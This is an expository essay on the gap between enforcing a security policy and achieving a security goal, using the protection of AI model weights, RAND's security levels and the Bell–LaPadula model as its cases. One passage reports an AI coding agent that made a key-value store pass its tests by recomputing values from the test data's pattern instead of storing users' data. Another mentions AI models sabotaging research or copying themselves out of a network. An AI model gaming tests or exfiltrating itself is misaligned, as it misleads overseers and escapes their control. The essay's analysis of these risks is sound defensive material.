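# Why enforcing a security policy perfectly does not make a system secure

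## Goals, policies and enforcement

A security policy is a statement of which actions a system allows and forbids. Enforcement is whatever makes the system obey the policy, such as a program that refuses to open a file, a locked door, or a requirement that two managers sign a form. The first formal work on computer security came out of the military, which wanted its computers to enforce the rule that people read only the secrets they need to know.

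Enforcement without a single failure is still only as good as the policy, and it is far from obvious that anyone can write a perfect policy. Yet it is easy to call a system secure because it enforces its policy. In the second edition of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Matt Bishop opens the chapter *Security Policies* by defining "secure" for a system in terms of its policy. The Department of Defense (1985) presented its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, an American standard for judging computers, as support for an "overall ADP system security policy" (ADP is automatic data processing), so an evaluator who worked from the criteria could take the policy as given. Readers may also equate security with enforcement when a scheme sorts protection into numbered levels, as the research organisation RAND (2024) does for AI developers.

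Policies are still useful in practice because a program can check a rule when somebody makes a request, for example, that the account has permission to open the file. It cannot check an outcome such as "no outsider ever obtains this file", which depends on what people do later and elsewhere. Somebody therefore has to translate the outcome into rules and build mechanisms to enforce them.

### A store of model weights

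The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its owner's restrictions. They are stored in one file that is expensive to produce. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, in addition to the cost of the data and the research behind the training methods. A thief who copies the file avoids these costs. According to RAND, he then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training. The computing power was estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models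 of its time had already leaked permanently.

A developer who kept the weights on a disk in a vault could not use them to serve customers or earn money. Customers expect the model to be online at all hours, usually through an interface that takes queries over the internet, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate the machines that run it. The size of the file helps the defender, because leading models take up terabytes, and copying that much data takes time and creates noticeable traffic. It also helps that most people who use the weights never need to read the file freely, so the developer can put it behind an interface that returns the model's answers and resists copying.

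Suppose a developer keeps 2 terabytes of weights in a protected store and has three rules. Only approved programs may read the store. Two people must approve each program. The machines that hold or run the weights may send only a limited amount of data out of the company each day. The security goal, the outcome the developer wants, is that no outsider obtains the weights.

### From the goal to the running system

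People have to take several steps to turn the goal into something the machines in the data centre can enforce. They begin with a threat model, a statement of who may attack, with what resources and by what routes. The developer in the example evidently considered a single dishonest employee, whom the two-person rule stops, and an intruder coming in over the network, whom the traffic limit slows down. The two-person rule would have looked much less useful if the threat model had included two employees working for the same foreign intelligence service.

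Designers derive a security policy from the threat model. In their survey *Security Policies*, Ross Anderson, Stajano and Lee describe a policy as the link between an understanding of threats and the design of a system. They also complain that many organisations use the term for a collection of platitudes. Their invented example, from a company called Megacorp, restricts data to staff with a "need-to-know" and orders staff to report all breaches at once. An engineer can't build a system from this policy because it doesn't specify who decides what staff need to know, how anyone would detect a breach, or whether the computer should enforce the rules or staff are trusted to follow them.

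Even a good written policy differs from the enforced policy, which is what the system checks. The developer's document requires approval by two people, but the software that guards the store checks for approvals from two different accounts. The two rules are equivalent as long as only its owner uses each account.

A security model is a mathematical description of the system and of what "secure" means for it. A model of the weight store might consist of a list of programs, the approvals each has received, a record of which programs have read the store, and a running total of the day's outbound traffic. The state is secure if every program on the record has approvals from two different accounts and the total is below the limit. Engineers can then try to prove that no sequence of operations leads from a secure state to an insecure one. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report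 for the US Air Force, James Anderson (1972) blamed much of the weakness of computers at the time on the lack of such models. Without one, designers added protections wherever they happened to think of them, and nobody could tell when the job was finished.

Anderson's order of work is still a good account of the whole chain from threats to implementation. The builders first define the threats, then model an ideal system that would withstand them. They turn the model into a design in increasing detail, showing formally at every stage that the design still matches the model. Finally, they implement the design on a real computer. At this stage Anderson worried about problems well outside the design, such as a secret way in that somebody had planted in the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions).

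### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it. The older defence, a barrier around the machine and everyone who used it, fails against a malicious user with a legitimate account, who is already inside. Anderson and his panel concluded that the defence had to be part of whatever controls the running of programs. They recommended the concept of a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised accesses. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions, such as "read" or "execute", in each cell.

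The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it. An attacker who can alter the mechanism can make it approve anything.
- It always operates. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they have no way of knowing that it meets the other two.

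Anderson used these requirements to criticise a commercial machine, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always operate. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

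Anderson himself listed limits of the reference monitor concept. It assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, that guards and locks protect the building, the terminals and the storage media, that the communication lines are safe, and that the hardware works. A reference monitor in front of the weight store can refuse every unapproved program, but it can't stop someone from stealing the disks.

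Engineers use a wider term, the trusted computing base, for all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the policy to hold. Ross Anderson and colleagues include people among those parts, along with hardware and software. In the example, the base includes the software that checks approvals, the processor it runs on, the equipment that counts outbound data, and the administrators who can change any of these. Which parts belong to the base depends on the policy. If they all work, the system enforces its policy, but that policy may still fail to protect the weights.

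Assurance is the evidence that a system meets its security goal, as distinct from the features it has. Bishop (2004), in *An Overview of Computer Security*, explains it with a bottle of aspirin. Buyers trust the pills because a government agency has tested the drug, because the maker follows manufacturing standards, and because the bottle has an unbroken seal. No drug maker used such seals until the 1980s, when one well-known company introduced them because somebody had contaminated its medicines at some point after they were made and before customers bought them. The testing and the factory standards gave no protection there. Evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Anderson pointed out that when a team of friendly attackers fails to break into a system, its owner has learned only that the state of its security is unknown. (No such team had failed yet, as far as he knew.)

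### The policy as an assumption

The textbook definition of "secure" as whatever the policy allows is less naive than it sounds, because Bishop had already set out two assumptions that it depends on and that everyone who designs a policy makes. The first is that the policy correctly and unambiguously divides the system's possible states into secure and insecure ones. The second is that the mechanisms keep the system out of the insecure states, which requires that together they cover the whole policy and that people have built, installed and administered them correctly. In his example, a bank's policy authorises its officers to move money between accounts, and an officer moves $100,000 into his own. The policy does not forbid this, but the bank would call it embezzlement.

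Bishop expresses the second assumption using sets. Let *Q* be the set of states that the policy classifies as secure, and *R* the set of states that the mechanisms let the system reach. The mechanisms are secure if *R* ⊆ *Q*, meaning the policy allows every reachable state. They are precise if *R* = *Q*, meaning the system can also reach every state the policy allows. They are broad if the system can reach a state outside *Q*, and Bishop says mechanisms are broad in practice. A store that never opens for anyone satisfies *R* ⊆ *Q*, so a developer whose customers need to use the store also has to consider precision.

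Let *G* be the set of states in which the security goal holds, which Bishop's definition does not include. The developer wants *R* ⊆ *G*. Perfect enforcement ensures *R* ⊆ *Q*, which guarantees *R* ⊆ *G* only when *Q* ⊆ *G*. The embezzler's transfer leads to a state that is in *Q* but not in *G*. No improvement to the bank's software would have stopped the transfer without changing the rule that the software applies.

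### Three gaps

The sets also leave out the possibility that the designers are wrong about the world the system runs in. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a vocabulary that covers this possibility. The paper is about software written by AI agents, and its main example is an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent reported about six times the original throughput, and its version passed every correctness test. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent kept only the pattern's starting number and recomputed the values on demand, instead of storing what users supplied. Nobody had written down that a store must keep arbitrary data, because nobody thought it needed saying, and the test data did not resemble real users' data. These are separate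 faults, because more realistic test data would not have added the missing requirement.

Their terms apply to security if the policy replaces the software's requirements, and the designers' assumptions, including the threat model, replace the test environment.

The requirement gap is the difference between what people want protected and what the policy covers. Suppose two people approve a backup program for the weight store. The program reads the weights and writes them to disks, which a courier takes to a storage firm. An employee there copies the disks and sells the copies. This breaks none of the three rules, because every program that read the store had two approvals and no data crossed the network. The rules govern who reads the store and how much data leaves over the network, but the developer wrote no rule about copies of the weights.

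The model gap is the difference between the environment the designers assumed and the real one. Bishop mentions a company that assesses its risks assuming that its network has no internet connection, until somebody plugs in a modem. A maintenance contractor at the AI developer could do the same by attaching a mobile-phone modem to one of the machines that run the model, so that he can fix faults from home. An intruder who found the modem could take control of an approved program and send the weights out through the contractor's connection. The equipment that limits outbound traffic would still work perfectly, but only at the exit the designers knew about.

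An evaluation gap occurs when a test or review accepts a system that breaks the stated policy in the environment its designers had in mind. Suppose the software controlling access to the store recognises approved programs by their file names. An employee obtains two approvals for a harmless program, then replaces its contents but keeps the name, and the altered program reads the weights without having been approved. The developer's testers had passed the software after seeing the store refuse unapproved programs with new names. The threat model included dishonest employees and the policy forbids what this one did, but the testers missed the flaw because they had not tried an altered program under an approved name.

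Perfect enforcement closes only the evaluation gap. If the mechanism never permits a forbidden action in the assumed environment, there is no violation for a test to miss, and the trick with the file name fails. Krentsel and colleagues reach the same conclusion about mathematical proof. A sound proof covers every case that the stated assumptions admit, including those no tester would think of, but it cannot show that the requirements match what people want or that the assumptions match the world. They argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can in general certify that either of these gaps is closed. Under perfect enforcement, the courier still collects the disks and the modem is still there. These problems need separate fixes, a new rule against unprotected copies for the disks and a search of the machine room for the modem.

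Which gap a failure belongs to depends on what the developer wrote down beforehand. If the threat model had listed unauthorised modems and an inspector had approved the machine room without looking behind the racks, the same modem and theft would be an evaluation gap, and the remedy would be a more thorough inspection. But the threat model did not list them, so an inspector could have checked every item on it and truthfully reported that all was in order.

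## What a security level promises

Buyers and regulators rarely have the time or access to study a system's policy and the evidence behind it, so several organisations have built schemes that assign systems a security level. A level may mean that the system enforces its policy, that experts have examined it with a given amount of care, or that it would withstand a particular kind of attacker. Critics complain that these schemes tend to equate security with enforcing a policy. Whether this is fair depends on what each scheme's levels mean, who decides that a system has reached one, and what they assume about the system's surroundings.

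### The Orange Book

The complaint best fits the oldest scheme, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria, known as the Orange Book. The Orange Book defines a secure system as one that controls access to information so that only properly authorised people, or programs acting for them, can read, write, create or delete it. It derives six requirements from this definition, none of which is that the system's security policy be a good one. The system must enforce an explicit policy, label its data by sensitivity, identify its users and keep a record of what they do. Independent evaluators must be able to check that it does all this, and the mechanisms that do it must be protected from tampering.

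The ratings run from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. In the C classes, users decide who may see their own files. From B1 upwards the system also compares a label on each file with the user's clearance, and users cannot override the result. Higher ratings require stronger evidence as well as more security functions. For the lower classes, evaluators relied mostly on testing. For B3, they also had to study the design documents and source code, and they could pass the system only if they found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable implementation errors.

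A1 required the same security functions as B3 but more proof. The developer had to write a mathematical model of the policy and prove that the model was consistent and sufficient to support the policy. It then had to write an abstract specification of what the trusted computing base does and show that this agreed with the model, using formal methods wherever suitable tools existed. The department accepted an informal argument that the actual hardware and software matched the specification. The developer also had to search formally for covert channels, which leak information through something not meant for communication, such as timing. It could leave a known channel in place if it justified doing so.

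An owner who replaced a B3 system with an A1 system therefore got the same rules and better reasons to believe that the system enforced them. This added assurance is worth paying for when an attacker needs only one error in the mechanism, but it would not have stopped the embezzler at the bank.

The department claimed no more than this for its ratings. Evaluators deliberately ignored the setting in which a customer would use a product, and a rating alone did not authorize its use in any setting. A separate official had to approve each complete system for its actual task and remained responsible for its security. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) explains the reasoning behind a companion guide, which set a minimum class for each value of a "risk index". The index is the gap between the clearance of the least trusted user and the sensitivity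 of the most secret data on the system. This is a kind of threat model, but it ranks potential attackers by how far the government trusts them and leaves out their skill and money.

### Common Criteria and Windows 2000

The Common Criteria, the international standard that succeeded the Orange Book, separates a product's requirements from confidence that the product meets them, which the older ratings had combined. A protection profile lists what a type of product should do and in what environment. An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how confident the evaluators are that a product meets its requirements. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro illustrated the difference with the example of a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A vendor sells him one with an accurate EAL4 rating showing that it very reliably paints the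 screen red, which is not what he needs.

Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, was writing about a certificate that Microsoft had obtained for Windows 2000. Microsoft had sponsored an evaluation against the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency had based on the Orange Book's C2 class. The evaluation was at EAL4, one level above the EAL3 that the profile required.

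The agency had written the profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to break in. The profile did not cover determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. The agency assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile, that users would cooperate, and that any other system the computer communicated with was under the same management and followed the same policy. An office computer with a web browser violates the last assumption when it connects to a website run by another organization.

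The profile is a clear case of security as enforcement. The National Security Agency started from three policy statements in an older Defense Department manual: only authorised users may use the system, they may reach only the information they need to know, and they are accountable for their actions. It derived all the security objectives from these statements, including one that the product should enforce the organisation's policies. For that reason it listed no threats, so a product could meet the whole profile without anyone having considered who might attack it.

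Shapiro took the profile to mean that owners should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it, or install software from developers they did not completely trust. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars on documents showing that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. His own research operating system, EROS, was a rival of sorts, and he expected it to reach EAL7 one day. But he acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial systems based on Unix were no better in this respect.

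Others thought the problem lay with readers. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004), a blog post, complained that people misunderstand and often overstate what an assurance level means. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) compared certification to a consumer magazine's seal of approval. It shows that the product has the features its maker advertises, but buyers must judge whether those features meet their needs. The security blog TaoSecurity, in *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), advised readers to look beyond the level to the profile. Chizmadia gave the same advice in *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), a mailing-list discussion of the certificate. He agreed that EAL4 was too low for a computer on the internet, but he saw the "true failure" in the profiles.

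None of these writers disputes Shapiro's facts. They all accept that nobody can tell from the level alone which attackers a product would resist, but they disagree about whether to blame the scheme or the people who quote it. The scheme deserves some of the blame. The agency had described the risk in the profile's intended environment as "moderate", and Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, attributed the word to a kind of "grade inflation". He explained that the Common Criteria community feared people would think assurance impossibly difficult, and so it modestly exaggerated what the levels achieve. Profiles are also optional. A vendor that doesn't use one writes its own requirements for the evaluators to check, and a customer who sees only "EAL4" on the box will not know what those requirements are.

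If an intruder on the internet had broken into a certified Windows 2000 computer, the loss would have come from a model gap, because the agency had assumed a closed and friendly network and the owner had connected the computer to an open one. An EAL7 evaluation against the same profile would not have narrowed that gap.

### Levels defined by the attacker

ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for control systems in places such as factories and power stations, defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system resists. A level 1 system resists people who break the rules casually or by accident, while a level 4 system resists people with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialised knowledge of control systems and strong motivation. The standards also distinguish the level an owner is aiming for, the level a product can provide if someone configures it correctly, and the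 level the plant has achieved. An owner can buy parts capable of level 3 and still run a plant that achieves only level 1.

RAND applied the same principle to AI developers. It sorted attacks on model weights into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the attackers' resources and abilities. It defined security levels SL1 to SL5 as the protection a system needs against each grade. It also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that a system at that level should have.

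| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Examples of measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, internal security reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Control over copies of the weights on the company's network, mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, searches of the premises for unauthorised devices |
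| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and state-sponsored groups | Special hardware for all external interfaces, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

To decide what belonged on the lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. It looked for evidence that somebody had used each one successfully. Where there was no public evidence, it kept a vector if several experts said attackers had used it in secret, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely.

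The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual ways to get data, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Physical entry includes seven vectors, from a planted device to a military takeover.

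Some of the 38 vectors involve no breach of an access rule. In distillation, a competitor trains a new model on the answers that the developer's model gives, without accessing the store. Another vector is access that the organisation has approved. RAND also listed additional, less secure copies of the data, such as the courier's disks that left the building in the earlier example.

Experts then scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each grade of attacker. Each score is an estimate of how likely it is that the most capable attackers in that grade could carry out the attack in a single operation and would accept its cost and risk. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with about SL1's protection. They counted an attack as a success if it helped the thief get closer to the weights, even if further steps remained.

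RAND used these scores to assign each safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it defends against. If experts score a vector 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, safeguards against it start at SL3. They also apply at SL4 and SL5, because each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so by this rule a company aiming for SL3 need not defend against them. RAND adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping defences in case one fails.

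The threshold is cautious, because an attack has to be only slightly feasible to count. But the scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower grades, so the contents of SL4 and SL5 depend on the least certain scores.

A more serious limitation is that the experts scored attacks on a company with only basic protection. The scores help a defender decide which attacks to worry about, but they do not show how well the recommended protections would stop those attacks. The belief that a company with everything on the SL3 list would probably defeat an OC3 attacker rests on the experts' judgement.

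### The definition and the list

Each of RAND's levels therefore has a definition and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. SL3 is defined as a system that can "likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders. Its benchmark is a list of the measures that RAND estimated such a system would need at minimum. If the estimate is right, a company that lacks many of these measures is probably not at SL3, but a company that has all of them may not be either. RAND recommended using the benchmarks to check whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect. It described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and meant them to inform, but not replace, a security team's decisions. It also warned that an overly prescriptive framework can shift an organisation's attention from its own needs to a predefined set of requirements.

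The lists would still have helped the developer with the protected weight store. SL2 includes control over copies of the weights, and SL3 includes searches for unauthorised devices, so a company that took both seriously would have had a good chance of noticing the courier's disks and the contractor's modem. These measures are on the lists because somebody had already thought of stray copies and stray devices. RAND assumed that capable attackers, especially states, also have methods that no security expert knows about. Most advanced intrusions have gone on for years by the time anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list based mainly on known attacks will therefore underestimate the most capable attackers.

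Even as defined, the security levels fall short of the security goal that no outsider obtains the weights. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it considered them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL4 means that a system can likely thwart *most* standard operations by leading state agencies. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each such operation, independently of the others. If ten target it over the years, the chance that it defeats them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. RAND estimated that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations of this kind a year, though not all against one company. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since RAND asked only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations.

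The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed about whether the benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker. If they are right, the extra measures above SL3 add little security for a great deal of money and inconvenience. Others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation, which would mean that no list of measures can satisfy the definition of SL5.

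They also agreed more easily on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which contributed most to security. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified. A company that follows the benchmark is therefore following a compromise between these views.

### The draft standard for SL5

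RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has been working since March 2025 on what it would take, and released a preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation and has access that a state has built up over decades. The standard is meant to protect research, software, and the inputs and outputs of models as well as the weights, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

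The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the controls contain blanks for organisations to fill in, and an overlay fills some of these and adds guidance for a particular use. For example, the control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve "organization-defined" commands and actions. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to concentrate on operations that involve protected models or their encryption keys, and require one of the two approvers for operations on weights to have the highest internal clearance. They leave the list of commands to the developer, who may forget to include backup jobs.

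The main measures in the draft are drastic by commercial standards:

- The protected network has no connection to any outside network. Machines that handle weights sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, and run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. A signature depends on a program's contents, so it would have defeated the employee who swapped the contents of an approved program and kept the name. A physical limit on outgoing data backs this up.
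- The rooms have shielding against electromagnetic leaks and double interlocking doors. Nobody may be in them alone.
- The chips that run the models must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer that hosts them or gets at the hardware.
- Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each step.
- The developer inspects components for counterfeits and tampering, and holds all data from outside in a separate staging area until it has passed a screening.

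The last of these measures is the clearest example of a control that a developer could enforce perfectly to little effect. The screening is meant to catch adversarial content, such as training data altered to plant a hidden flaw in a model. Thiergart and colleagues state that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A developer could therefore screen every file, admit only those that pass, and still admit a poisoned one. Thiergart and colleagues require the screening anyway, together with investment in better detection, and list the feasibility of detection among their open questions.

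Their other two main questions are equally basic. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance network links between sites against such a state. If nobody can secure the links, developers would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, and might have to give up training a model at several sites at once. The hardware is not ready either. Chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models, and current chips cannot prevent composition attacks, in which individually permitted operations combine to export data.

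The draft is also deliberately incomplete. It covers the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Many other controls have not been added yet. The draft counts an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider, but this version contains no measures specifically against such a model. NIST (2025) has a separate project to write overlays for AI systems, including one for developers.

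Thiergart and colleagues adapted the American government's rules for buildings that hold its most sensitive intelligence. In their draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building, and a company clearance replaces the government one. An AI developer that followed the draft would therefore have its own staff decide whether its buildings met the standard, whereas the Orange Book required a manufacturer to convince outside evaluators.

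### What developers have committed to

AI companies' own frameworks mostly promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will apply certain safeguards. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a common example. If a model could help unskilled people carry out cyberattacks, the developer must train it to refuse such requests, and must also prevent theft of the weights, because a thief could train the refusals away. Companies set the threshold at different levels, for instance at the abilities of a terrorist or a hacking group.

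RAND found that the levels in the first of these policies, including Anthropic's from September 2023 and OpenAI's from December 2023, often specified which attackers a model should be safe from. The policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures, and RAND offered its benchmarks as a rough blueprint. These early policies had the opposite fault to the Windows 2000 profile, because they named an attacker but did not give an engineer enough detail to build a system.

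AI Lab Watch, a site that criticises the safety practices of AI companies, later judged that the published policies provided only SL3 or SL4 protection for powerful AI. It called this very inadequate. By RAND's definitions, SL3 does not cover even routine operations by leading state agencies. SL4 covers those, but not the operations that those states prioritise most, and a model that can speed up AI research is a likely target of such an operation. AI Lab Watch argued that if a rival can immediately steal such a model, the developer has no lead it can use to work on safety. It also expected companies to break the policies they had.

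A company may have good reasons to exclude the strongest attackers from its security promise. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches that level. A company can't truthfully promise to stop every attacker, but it can promise to stop some, provided the promise is always stated with its exclusion. That exclusion is easily dropped when people say "We have SL3 security", just as it was when they said "Windows has an EAL4 certificate". Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't commit their companies to it.

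### Whether levels equate security with enforcement

| Scheme | What a level means | Who decides | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | The system has certain functions and enforces its access policy, with better evidence at higher classes | Government evaluators, then an official who approves the complete system | The policy protects what matters |
| Common Criteria | Evaluators have a certain confidence that a product meets stated requirements | Independent evaluators | The requirements and surroundings match the buyer's |
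| ISA/IEC 62443 | The system resists attackers with certain skills, resources and motives | The owner sets the target | The owner has judged the likely attackers correctly |
| RAND | The system probably defeats most attacks of a certain grade | Nobody, since RAND set up no compliance regime | The measures also work against attacks that nobody has listed |
| SL5 draft | The system could plausibly defeat the most capable states | The company's own security officer, for the buildings | Vetting, data screening and network links will prove strong enough |

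The complaint is right about the Orange Book and the profile Microsoft used for Windows 2000, because in both cases evaluators started with a policy and asked how well the product enforced it. It is only partly right about the Common Criteria in general, since someone could write a profile that assumes hostile attackers. A high assurance level would then be evidence that the product meets something closer to the buyer's goal.

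ISA/IEC 62443 and RAND define security by the attackers a system can resist, rather than by how well it enforces its policy. An A1 rating is evidence that the system stays within *Q*, the states its policy allows. SL3 is a claim that the system will probably stay within *G*, the states in which the weights are safe, when an OC3 attacker targets it. A mistake in the policy can therefore make a system fall short of SL3 even if it enforces the policy perfectly, because a thief who exploits the mistake still obtains the weights.

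However, nobody can check such a level directly. An evaluator can check an A1 proof for errors, but can't ask a foreign intelligence service to attack a data centre as hard as it can. RAND called it challenging and even controversial to assess which real systems meet its requirements. A list of measures is much easier to check, and a company under pressure to show progress has a strong incentive to report how much of the list it has completed. If "we are at SL3" comes to mean "we have done everything on the SL3 list", the list has become the policy, and the complaint applies to RAND's levels as well.

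Suppose a developer does everything on the SL3 list, and a disgruntled employee then steals the weights by an easy method that nobody had thought to list. The developer is at SL3 according to the list, but by RAND's definition it was not at SL3 even before the theft.

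## Systems that meet a formal definition of security and still leak

A system can satisfy the best-known mathematical definition of security in every state it reaches and still give every secret to anyone who asks. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed that definition at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s by turning the military's rules for secret documents into mathematics. Their model became the most widely accepted basis for verifying that a system was secure. A mathematical definition ought to prevent disputes like the one over what SL3 means, because anyone who accepts the definition can check a proof that a system meets it.

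### The Bell–LaPadula model

The model consists of subjects (users and the programs acting for them) and objects, such as files. Each has a label from an ordered set, for example public, secret and top secret. One label dominates another if it is equal or higher. Some labels may be incomparable, such as those of two projects whose staff must not read each other's files. A subject's clearance is the highest label it may work at. Its current level can be lower, so someone cleared for secrets can also write public documents.

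A state of the system contains all the labels, a table of permissions, and a list of the accesses that subjects have at that moment, such as "this program is reading that file". The state is secure if every access on the list obeys three rules:

- **No reading up.** A subject may read an object only if the subject's clearance dominates the object's label.
- **No writing down.** A subject may alter an object only if the object's label dominates the subject's current level, and may read only objects whose labels its current level dominates. Bell and LaPadula called this the \*-property, or "star property". Designers can exempt subjects they trust.
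- **Permission.** The table must list the access as permitted.

The second rule defends against Trojan horses, programs that a user runs in good faith and that secretly do something else. If a user cleared for secrets runs one, it can read secret files without breaking the first rule, but the second rule stops it from copying their contents into a public file.

A system is secure if every state it can reach is secure. By Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem, this is true if and only if the system starts in a secure state and every step meets two conditions. The step must add no access that would break the rules under the new state's labels, and it must withdraw any existing access that would now break them.

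The proof is by induction. The first state is secure by assumption. Suppose state *n* is secure. Every access in state *n* + 1 is either new or left over from state *n*. New accesses obey the rules by the first condition, and leftover accesses obey them by the second. State *n* + 1 is therefore secure, and the same argument applies to every later state.

### A theorem that holds for any definition

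In 1985 McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, argued in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* that the theorem gave no reason to trust systems built on the model, although the model's supporters had cited it as one. He replaced the rule against writing down with its reverse, so that a subject could write to any object at or below its own level. A program could then copy secrets into unclassified files or, in his example, the Washington Post. He called a state secure if it obeyed this rule and the other two, and proved the Basic Security Theorem for the new definition with essentially the same induction.

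The proof works because it never uses the content of the rules. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, pointed out that one can construct a similar theorem for any property of a state that a computer can check. If *Q* is again the set of states that count as secure, the theorem shows how to keep a system inside *Q*, whatever *Q* is, but provides no evidence that anybody would want the states in *Q*.

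McLean also thought the theorem was almost no help to engineers, because its conditions only restate what engineers have to show. He complained that the security community still expected every new definition of security to have its own version of the theorem. He added that Bell and LaPadula seem to have claimed much less for it than their supporters did. The two men wanted to show that security is "inductive", meaning that a system that preserves security at each step preserves it forever.

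### System Z

McLean's second objection was to the definition itself. His 1987 conference paper *Reasoning About Security Models* describes an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever a subject asks for any kind of access to an object, System Z gives every subject and object the lowest label, records the permission in the table, and grants the access.

Suppose the AI developer runs its weight store on System Z with two labels, secret and public. A training program with a secret clearance is writing the weights to a secret file. A web program with a public clearance maintains a download page that anyone can read. The web program contains a Trojan horse, which makes two requests.

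| State | Labels | Current accesses | Why the state is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Start | Training program and weights secret, web program and page public | Training program writes weights | Program and file have the same label |
| 1. Web program has asked to read the weights | All public | As before, and web program reads weights | All labels are equal, and the table now lists the new access |
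| 2. Web program has asked to write to the page | All public | As before, and web program writes to page | All labels are equal, and the table lists all three accesses |

In state 2 the web program copies the weights to the page, and outsiders download them. No program has read up or written down, because everything has the same label by the time any program gets access. Both conditions of the Basic Security Theorem hold at each step, since they compare each access with the new labels. An evaluator who relied only on the definition would have to certify the system.

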